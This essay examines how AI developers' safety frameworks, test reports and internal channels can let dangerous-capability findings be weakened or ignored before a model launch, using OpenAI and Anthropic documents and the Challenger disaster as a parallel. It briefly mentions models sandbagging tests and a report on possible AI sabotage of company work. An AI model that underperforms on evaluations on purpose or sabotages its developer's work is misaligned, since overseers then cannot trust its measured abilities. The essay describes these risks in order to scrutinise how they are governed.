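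Another solution is to require safeguards unless a test shows that the model doesn't need them, which is roughly how version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy worked. An untested model would have to wait, which is worth 80, while the perfect test is worth 98, so every recipient in the table gains 18 from it. But the recipient who bears 2 percent of the harm would do best with a test that cleared every model, because that would be worth 99. Such a rule therefore creates a temptation to weaken the test instead of skipping it, and a developer has several ways to do that.

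### Which dangers a developer tracks

In 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of danger: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2025, it reduced the list to three: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. It measures these for every launch the framework covers. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of five "research categories", which it studies but has not given High and Critical thresholds, and removed persuasion from the framework.

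OpenAI explained these changes by saying that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. It also made self-improvement, previously part of autonomy, a separate category.

The new list includes only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurability requirement is the easiest to abuse, because a developer can leave out a danger that has no good test, and the same developer decides how much to spend on creating one.

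In its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI lists harmful manipulation among the risks it must manage. But it defines no capability levels for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory, and says that monitoring after launch may work better than testing beforehand. A developer can therefore list a danger and still be very unlikely to delay a launch because of it.

Anthropic also added some risks to its policy and removed others in 2026. Version 3.0 added sabotage by AI systems that have access to sensitive assets, and divided chemical and biological weapons into known and novel ones. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, and references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had not made a formal category. Williams and Freund note that the policy doesn't explain why, though Anthropic may have decided that these dangers were unlikely to lead to catastrophe.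 Version 3.4 still had no cybersecurity threshold in July, two months before OpenAI announced that Astra had met OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold. Anthropic may address cyber risks in other documents, since it covers some of its legal duties separately.

Removing a danger from a framework's list makes a launch easier, and so does moving it to a list without thresholds. Outsiders can see either change by comparing successive versions of the framework. A removal is more worrying if the developer gives no reason or if its next model was likely to score high on that danger.

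### Where the thresholds lie

How high a threshold is depends partly on what the developer compares its model with. OpenAI's biological threshold is based on how much more a model helps novices than the tools of 2021 did, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is based on a comparison with a hypothetical world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Both baselines are cautious because they stay fixed while public models improve. A developer that compared each new model with the latest competing model might never find a significant increase in danger.

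Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has become harder to reach. In 2025 it had two such thresholds, the lower being a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Reaching it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, which Anthropic redefined in April and again in July. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because AI is automating the research.

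In the July revision, Anthropic settled an internal question about whether AI tools would cross the threshold if they dramatically sped up progress but only offset a slowdown in other sources of progress, leaving the overall pace constant. It decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, which it intends as a sign of runaway acceleration. That is a coherent thing to look for, but a lower threshold would give the directors an earlier warning, and Anthropic says in its policy that adding one may be sensible.

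A developer can also change which safeguards a threshold triggers. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, the same month it first applied ASL-3. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference to the risk. The argument may be right, but it is reasonable to question a developer that adjusts a standard just before having to meet it.

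Vague wording also favors a launch. The phrase "significantly help" leaves the decision-maker more discretion than a score the developer published before running the test. OpenAI sets scores in advance for its automated tests, but reviewers can still weigh other evidence. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is a real difficulty, but staff who choose tests after seeing early results can more easily choose reassuring ones.

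Outsiders can compare the dates in a framework's changelog with launch dates. They can also check whether the published test report states the threshold in the same words as the framework in force when testing began.

### Tests that can only rule danger out

A model that fails a basic biology exam probably can't guide somebody through making a weapon, but passing doesn't show that it can, because laboratory work also takes practical skill. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its own tests can likewise rule danger out but not confirm it.

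Suppose a test of this kind never clears a dangerous model but also fails to clear half of the safe ones. In the worked example, a model that the test does not clear has an 18 percent chance of being dangerous. A recipient who bears all the harm waits when the model is not cleared and gains 9 from the test, while one who bears a tenth of the harm launches anyway and gains nothing. As models improve, the test clears fewer of the safe ones, until its results provide no information.

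Anthropic says it has reached roughly this point in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the results don't make a strong case that it is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky wrote that nine months after applying ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

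Treating an ambiguous result as no finding favors a launch. Both companies have instead applied safeguards because they could not rule the danger out, even though the lack of proof gave them an excuse to do nothing. This is the best evidence against a cynical view of developers' incentives. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if the precaution required a long pause, since Anthropic found ASL-3 manageable.

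One drawback of precaution is that once a developer has added safeguards, it has less reason to pay for a slow experiment that would show how dangerous the model is. Anthropic found that its uncertainty about the danger made its case for action by the rest of the industry weak.

In a published test report, "we found no evidence that the model can do this" is a much weaker claim than "our tests rule out that it can". Readers can check whether the developer ran any test that could have confirmed the danger. If every test listed could only have cleared the model, the developer could not have proved that it was dangerous.

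### How hard the testers try

A model's test scores depend on how much effort the testers put in. Suppose a developer's threshold is a score of 60 on a set of hacking tasks. The model scores 42 with simple instructions and 55 with better software tools, and would score 66 after two weeks of specialized training. A team that stops at 55 would report accurate scores that place the model below the threshold.

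A developer may be tempted to keep working while results look worrying for the wrong reasons, such as a faulty test, and to stop when they look reassuring. OpenAI's standard guards against some of this by calling for tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best supporting software available. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's files, testers should also train it further, as an attacker could. The framework also considers sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. If testers can't overcome it, OpenAI's possible responses include assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

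Anthropic's first policy required it to use 1 percent of its computing power to draw out a model's abilities. In 2024 the company replaced this with a requirement to match the effort it expects from attackers. The new rule is closer to what matters, since 1 percent could be too much or too little. But it is harder for outsiders to check, because the effort of a hypothetical attacker is a matter of opinion, while they could have checked the percentage if Anthropic had published its computing use.

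A good test report gives the hours, computing power and tools that testers used, and shows whether scores were still rising when they stopped. If independent researchers get much higher scores soon after launch, that suggests the developer stopped testing too early.

### How much time they get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for later models, a change one current tester called reckless.

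The report is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance because it has eight sources, but we cannot tell from the number of days which tests OpenAI dropped. Four days after the report, OpenAI published its revised framework, arguing that more frequent launches require automated tests that can keep up, with occasional deeper investigations to check them. Automation can do in hours what once took people weeks, and a small update to a model that testers already know needs less work than a new model.

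A short deadline affects some tests more than others. A developer can run a multiple-choice exam overnight, but a laboratory trial with volunteers takes months. Cutting the time therefore tends to remove the tests that could confirm a danger and leave those that can only rule it out. Delay also matters more to someone who bears little of the harm. Suppose the perfect test in the worked example delayed the launch, causing a loss of 5. A recipient who bears all the harm would still run the test, because it is worth 18 to them, but one who bears a tenth would not, because it is worth only 3.

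Longer gaps between tests can be a good sign. In October 2024, Anthropic raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months of improvements to six, while keeping its rule about increases in effective computing power. It had found that the shorter interval made teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. For outsiders, whether a developer's slowest important test finished before the launch therefore matters more than how often the developer tests.

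A law could also require a minimum wait before internal deployment. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes barring staff from using a new version of a model, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after the developer has filed a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor. The period might start at 10 days and rise to as many as 90. Since the developer would have to wait whether or not it tested, testing during those days would cause no extra delay. The proposal lets developers continue training in the meantime because, if they had to stop, they would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

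Outside testers could take over some of the developer's decisions about what to test. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Anthropic is also expanding this kind of work, according to Huo (2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*), though questions remain about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, says one difficulty is that many of its employees know people in AI safety organizations socially and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. Outside testing weakens the developer's control most when the testers choose their own tests and can publish the results without permission.

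### When a competitor launches first

Suppose a competitor has already released a model that makes the same attack possible. The developer's own dangerous model might then add harm of only 15 instead of 500. Waiting costs 20, so even a recipient who bears all the harm would launch whatever the test showed, and the test is worthless even though nobody has behaved selfishly. If the added harm is actually 100, the same recipient should wait after a bad result, and the test is worth 8. An executive who wants to launch can therefore justify it by arguing that the added harm is low, and outsiders will find it hard to prove the executive wrong.

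OpenAI's clause on competitors is fairly strict, since it requires rigorous confirmation of what the other company has done. But competitors also influence ordinary decisions, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI must announce a formal change to its requirements, but the framework does not require it to announce how much the baseline affected the group's advice.

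Version 2 of Anthropic's policy had a looser trigger, because it applied when another developer was "about to" pass a threshold. Executives who expect a competitor to launch soon can invoke such a clause more easily than one that requires a confirmed release. Williams and Freund also point out that keeping the pause commitment and relying on the exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its model added little risk, even when it added a lot.

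In version 3.4, if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes that it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match their overall level of protection, and to delay if necessary. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and this uncertainty removes the obligation to wait.

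A clause about competitors favors a launch if the developer can invoke it based on a forecast, decide for itself whether it applies, and not disclose that it used it. Readers can check which of these the framework allows. When a developer cites a competitor, it is useful to know which model it means, what evidence it has about that model's safeguards, and whether it reached its view before or after seeing its own test results.

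## How results are summarized on the way up

Test teams rarely hand raw results to the person who decides. A round of testing can produce thousands of scored answers, notes from dozens of hours of red-teaming, and disagreements among staff about what the results mean. A chief executive may have time to read only two pages, and a director only one line of a table. It therefore matters who shortens the results and what the developer requires them to keep.

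### The documents at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for two reports, both written for the Safety Advisory Group. The Capabilities Report contains a model's scores on the automated tests and any "noteworthy observations" that should affect how the group reads them. The Safeguards Report, on a model that has crossed a threshold, must cover more:

- the ways severe harm could happen, and the safeguards against each
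- how well those safeguards work
- the residual risk
- any notable limitations of the information

The last item gives a worried author an obvious place to write "we only had four days", whereas in a Capabilities Report the author would first have to decide whether that counts as noteworthy.

OpenAI doesn't require either report to go to the chief executive. The group sends leadership its recommendation, its reasons and the risks it sees, so the chief executive may be reading a summary of a summary. Directors on the Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from leadership, but they have to know what to ask for.

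The written justification for accepting a model's risk, which OpenAI added in May 2026, is most useful for its list of conditions under which the justification might fail. Suppose OpenAI accepts a risk because a filter blocks nearly every dangerous request. If somebody later publishes a way around the filter, anyone who has the document can see that the decision needs review.

In September 2026 OpenAI began asking for something closer to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used this method. The writer of a safety case states the conclusion, the claims behind it and the evidence for each claim, so a reader who disagrees can point to the step they reject. OpenAI wants safety cases for training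 runs rather than launches, and calls them an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. The safety case covers how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone other than the author looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. The launch process in the Preparedness Framework has neither a dissent report nor vetoes of this kind.

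### The documents at Anthropic

Anthropic's earlier capability reports each covered one model. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the teams responsible for biology, cybersecurity and automated research tested the model and wrote the capability report. A separate Alignment Stress Testing team then wrote a critique of it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive received both the report and the critique, according to the model's system card, the test report Anthropic publishes with each new model. They therefore did not have to rely on the teams that wrote the capability report to point out its weaknesses.

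Risk Reports, which Anthropic introduced that same month, cover the company's models as a whole. For each danger, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the harm could occur, what the models can do, which safeguards exist and how much risk remains. Anthropic estimates both its marginal risk and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate makes it harder to call a risk low only because competitors' models are just as dangerous. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, the August report also covered two internal models, one somewhat more capable than the public Mythos 5.

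| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Capabilities Report | Staff, unspecified | Safety Advisory Group | Automated test scores, noteworthy observations |
| OpenAI Safeguards Report | Staff, unspecified | Safety Advisory Group | Routes to harm, safeguards, residual risk, limitations |
| OpenAI written justification | OpenAI, using advice from the group and outside experts | OpenAI keeps it on record | Why the risk is acceptable, and what could change that |
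| OpenAI safety case | Team responsible for the training run | Senior leaders; the Safety and Security Committee and auditors have access | Training, containment, monitoring, dissent report |
| Anthropic capability report | Test teams, with a critique by another team | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Test results and distance from thresholds |
| Anthropic Risk Report | Anthropic staff | Executives, board, Long-Term Benefit Trust, staff and, with redactions, the public | Threats, capabilities, safeguards, risk levels |

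### From a score of 0.613 to "very low"

One finding in the February Risk Report can be traced almost all the way up the company. Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, especially AI research, and so dangerously speed up progress. The threshold in force at launch was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, above the cutoff of 0.6 that the set's designer had chosen by judgment. A score below the cutoff would have ruled out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model also scored near the maximum on most tasks in another set, and an experimental set of supporting tools more than doubled its performance on one test. These scores no longer ruled out that the model could replace a researcher, though they didn't show that it could.

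Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most skeptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent.

Five of the 16 gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had an easier or different threshold in mind when they answered or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

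| Stage | Result or wording | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | 0.613, against a cutoff of 0.6 | |
| Survey, first answers | 11 of 16 say below 50 percent | How far below |
| Survey, after follow-up | 15 of 16 say below 50 percent, one gives no direct answer | |
| Risk Report, evidence table | "None of the participants" | The five first answers, the missing answer and the word "modest" |
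| Risk Report, summary | "Far from" full automation | The score above the cutoff and the survey |
| Risk Report, rating | "Very low" | The difficulty of ruling the danger out |

METR considered the omission of the word "modest" a minor issue, but participants' answers depended on how good the tools were. According to the system card, some participants thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful tools.

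Anthropic kept several qualifications. It printed the score and the cutoff side by side, admitted that low capability was getting harder to demonstrate, and disclosed the five first answers in the system card. In the detailed section, it described the model both as "not at (or very close to)" full automation and as far from it. The summary included only the more reassuring description. A director who read both documents in full would have had a fairly accurate picture, apart from the missing answer, but the summary table alone would have given them no reason to ask questions.

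### What METR made of it

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. If all 16 participants had put the chance at 40 percent, which few people would call very low, they would all have chosen the lowest answer and Anthropic could have written the same sentence. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 percent" or letting participants write in any number.

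METR also objected to the survey's framing, because the opening told employees that Anthropic would use the results to rule a higher safety level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more danger. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of those conversations. METR already doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own research on programmers.

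METR also objected to the argument itself, because ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. Research could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the direction. METR wanted an explicit argument, too, for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology.

METR agreed with the original Risk Report's conclusion largely because of evidence outside the report, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR's own tests supported the conclusion, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. The people deciding on the launch could not have had the evidence from public use.

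### Where meaning gets lost

**Several test results are reduced to a single yes or no.** A model just below a threshold gets the same answer as one far below it. Readers can check whether the developer gives each score next to its cutoff. A developer can also combine results cautiously, as Anthropic did when it counted the highest score any version of Opus 4.6 reached during training.

A result can also be left out because the summary has no category for it. Opus 4.6 scored so high on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that the tests could no longer track progress, and it showed signs of abilities the company had expected only later. But the four dangers rated in the February Risk Report don't include hacking. If no risk rating covers a striking result in a system card, people who read only the ratings may never have learned of it.

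**"Holistic judgment" replaces the score.** OpenAI uses this phrase in both frameworks for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. Some judgment is necessary because a test can be faulty, but the phrase could describe either a careful weighing of evidence or an excuse. It is a good sign if the developer gives a specific written reason whenever its conclusion differs from what the scores suggest. Readers can also check whether the developer's judgment ever counts against a launch, as OpenAI's has when it could not rule out a danger.

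In the February summary table, Anthropic rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Just below the table, it left out that uncertainty and wrote that risks were low for all of its priority threats and that its work passed a cost-benefit test.

Summaries can also understate uncertainty when a conclusion depends on several claims. If four independent claims each have a 90 percent chance of being true, and a launch is safe only if all four are true, the chance that it is safe is about 66 percent (0.9⁴). A memo that calls each claim "very likely" could easily lead a director to assume a higher figure. Readers can look for a number or range attached to the conclusion, and compare the shortest version of a finding with the longest.

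**Report authors work for the person who decides whether to launch.** An author who knows the chief executive wants to launch may soften the wording without being asked. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have final approval over the Risk Report, which the board uses to judge their decisions. A separate critique that reaches the board unedited would be reassuring.

Deadlines make this worse, so a test report finished only days before launch is a warning sign. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Anthropic's staff, also short of time, used Opus 4.6 itself to fix the software that tested it and to analyze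 the results. The company didn't think this had posed a significant risk, but warned that teams might accept code they don't fully understand.

**Redaction hides some of the evidence.** Anthropic published a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Its technical staff could read the full version, but Anthropic removed text from the public one that could help people misuse the model, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. These reasons are sensible, and readers can at least see from the marked gaps that something is missing.

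When a developer leaves evidence out of a report entirely, no blacked-out passage shows that it is missing. METR found no redactions to assess in the section on automated research, but the argument there relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and the survey. It therefore helps to look for claims whose evidence the developer describes but doesn't show, as well as for blacked-out passages.

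### The O-ring warnings before Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Rubber seals less well when it is cold, and the morning was unusually cold for Florida.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA on a conference call not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged their evidence. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then recommended launching, although their engineers still objected. In their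 one-page recommendation, the managers called the temperature data inconclusive and left out the objections.

The Marshall managers did not tell the senior officials who decided whether to launch about the dispute. A presidential commission led by William Rogers later concluded that those officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

The engineers' charts had also made the danger hard to see, because they focused on flights with O-ring damage. The commission added the flights without damage. O-rings had shown signs of heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

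An AI developer can mishandle a finding in similar ways. An advisory group, like Marshall's managers, can settle an argument and pass on only the outcome, and the developer can treat inconclusive evidence of danger as a reason to go ahead. Anthropic's follow-up conversations faintly resemble Thiokol's break, since in both cases people replaced a first answer that pointed to danger with a more reassuring one. But METR found no sign of strong pressure at Anthropic, and the company disclosed that five people had first answered differently.

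The comparison has limits. Thiokol's engineers had damaged O-rings from earlier flights, and they could suggest waiting for a warmer day. A test team that cannot rule out a biological danger has no damaged parts to show and may not know how long a delay to ask for. The chief executive of an AI developer is much closer to the test team than NASA's top officials were to Thiokol's engineers, so a warning is more likely to reach the chief executive in diluted form than not to arrive. Harm from a model might also come months later through a stranger's actions, and would then be much harder to trace to a misleading memo.

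### Remedies

Sending the same report to executives and directors at the same time would prevent the failure at Marshall, where middle managers kept a dispute to themselves. It would not help directors who read only two pages of a two-hundred-page report. The test team could write those two pages itself, and executives could add comments but not edit them. Neither company has promised this. Anthropic used to do something close to it by sending the board the capability report before acting on a decision, but the executives had already decided by then.

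Giving staff access to a report lets those who know the details check how it summarizes them. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with its "regular-clearance" staff, whereas OpenAI's employees can only ask for a summary. Any survey participant who read the claim about "none of the participants" could have noticed that it was wrong about one person, but METR's review made the error public, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

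Written dissent preserves an objection even when the decision-maker rejects it. OpenAI's dissent report also makes objecting someone's job, so it takes less courage. The report could still become a formality if the same agreeable colleague writes it every time.

Dissent also depends on people feeling safe. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their account is disputed, but if they are right about the fear, it will affect what people are willing to put in a dissent report.

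Outside review has the best record of these remedies so far. METR saw unpublished material, caught a factual error and explained why a correct conclusion can still rest on weak evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on an unredacted copy, was more positive and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR reviewed both versions.

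But these reviews come too late to affect a launch. METR began its official review of the automated research section on March 6 and delivered it on April 27, more than two months after Opus 4.6 became public. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact sensitive details but not block a review.

Anthropic's policy didn't require this review. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 requires outside review only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. A highly capable model is one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic had concluded in the Risk Report that its models could not do this. METR found that conclusion poorly supported, but it was a reason the policy didn't require outside review.

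OpenAI invited four outside organizations to examine its safety work in November 2026, and a dispute over access soon followed. One of them, Apollo Research, was to send six evaluators for four months. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. To judge how far to rely on any outside review, readers need to know what the reviewers saw, when they saw it and whether the developer could have stopped them from publishing.

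## What staff, auditors and regulators can do when a finding is ignored

A chief executive can read an accurate and alarming report and still decide to launch. If the board doesn't step in, only the developer's employees, its auditors and governments are left to object. They can rarely cancel a launch themselves, but they can take the matter to someone who could, or make the developer face consequences afterward.

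### Raising a concern at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct very differently from "AI safety concerns". OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, interviews those involved and normally updates the employee who made it within 30 days. It may also notify the board's Audit Committee.

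When someone raises a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. They may conclude that it was a business or policy decision made with appropriate involvement. Otherwise, they can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

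An OpenAI employee who thinks the chief executive has misjudged a biological risk gets a review of how the decision was made, which may not include a second opinion on the risk. If the chief executive read the test results, heard the advisory group and overruled it, Compliance could properly close the case even if the employee is right about the danger. A process for finding missing information is poorly suited to a finding that the decision-maker has seen and rejected, though OpenAI can't reopen every launch that somebody dislikes.

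OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern, but an intentional breach of a safety policy counts as misconduct. Employees who believe leadership knowingly broke the framework are therefore more likely to get an investigation if they allege intent.

Compliance also manages the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. An employee with a misconduct complaint about Compliance can go to legal, human resources or security staff instead. For safety concerns, the only alternative the policy names is ordinary discussion with colleagues and managers, which the employee may already have tried. The policy offers no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee, even for a complaint about the chief executive. But employees may go to an outside authority, such as California's attorney general, without telling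 OpenAI first.

### Reporting noncompliance at Anthropic

Anthropic's channel covers possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, described an early version in which reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. The officer was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. An employee who thought that Kaplan and the chief executive had wrongly approved a launch would have had to complain to Kaplan or Daniela Amodei.

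Anthropic expanded its channel for reporting breaches in February 2026 and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to its policy update page. Under version 3.4 of the policy, staff can raise a concern with the officer or with at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must still tell the board promptly about a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk.

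If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. That is an improvement, but the policy doesn't require that member to be independent. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both on the board, so as written, either of them could fill the role. Requiring a director elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would make it clear that the role must go to someone independent.

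Employees can also report noncompliance only when somebody may have broken a rule. Since Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, an employee who thinks a launch is too dangerous may have no breach to report. Fewer employees can now check all the evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped giving completely unredacted Risk Reports to all regular-clearance staff, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions.

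### Whether staff can rely on these channels

Both companies forbid retaliation, but an employee may not be able to enforce an internal policy in court. AIWI points out that American technology companies usually employ people "at will", which lets management dismiss them for almost any reason, and that contracts often disclaim any rights the policies might seem to create. It also cites research finding that people who complained internally account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that people who report internally can still face retaliation, but not that internal reports are riskier than external ones, since most people complain to their employer first.

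The channels are also slow. If a tester files a misconduct report three weeks before a launch, OpenAI's 30-day update may arrive nine days after the launch. A quarterly report to Anthropic's board could take longer. Neither policy delays a launch while a complaint is being investigated, although a board that learned of the complaint in time could order a delay.

### Internal audit and the three lines model

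Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called the three lines. The first line runs the activity that creates the risk. The second line advises and monitors the first, and the third, internal audit, checks the work of both. Jonas Schuett applied this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). At a frontier developer, the research and product teams would be the first line, and a risk or compliance team would be the second.

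Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board, usually through its audit committee, so that the managers they check do not control what they write. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that internal auditors could identify ineffective risk practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Their reporting line to the board would also make them a natural choice to receive complaints about the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer.

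An auditor investigating an ignored finding would start with the raw test results and follow them through each report to the final decision. The auditor would check whether staff applied the threshold as written, whether the adviser's objection reached the decision-maker and whether the developer met any conditions it attached to the launch. Internal auditors usually do this afterward and on a sample, so they are more likely to detect repeated failures than a single bad decision. Suppose a developer launched 12 models last year and an auditor examines four at random. If the developer mishandled one launch, the auditor has a one in three chance of picking it. If it mishandled three, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 75 percent.

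The three lines model has a mixed record. Many banks used it before the 2008 financial crisis and still took ruinous risks. A second line can defer to a profitable first line, and auditors can check that every form is complete without understanding the danger. At an AI developer, an auditor who can't interpret the results of a biology test would have to rely on an expert, perhaps from the team under review.

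Like most large listed companies, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have internal audit departments, but it is not publicly clear how far they examine dangerous capability findings. OpenAI has an Audit Committee and a Compliance team, and its Frontier Governance Framework mentions continuing legal and compliance reviews, which are second-line work rather than internal audit. The framework does not name an internal audit team for model risks. Anthropic promises a regular "internal review" of how it carries out its policy, but does not specify who does the review or whether they answer to the board.

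A third party reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but it checks only whether the company followed procedure, not whether its decisions were right. The reviewer could discover that executives had approved a report without sending it to the Trust, but would have no reason to object if they sent it and then accepted far too high a risk. The policy includes no commitment to publish the results of this review, which is separate from outside review of the Risk Reports.

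In an October 2024 account of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step. It judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. A procedural review would easily catch the late tests but might miss the weak ones, which mattered more because they could have made a dangerous model look safe.

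### What the law requires of an internal decision

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest that any of these rules come to requiring three lines. The code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Under the safety chapter, a signatory must assign four responsibilities:

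- overseeing how the company manages severe risks, normally through a board committee or another independent body
- owning the risks, which falls to executives who run activities such as research and product development
- supporting and monitoring that work
- giving the board assurance that it is adequate, with help from internal audit or an equivalent

The code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient, in which the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. A Responsible Scaling Officer who led research would not qualify, so the developer would have to give the monitoring role to someone else or show that its own arrangement was suitable.

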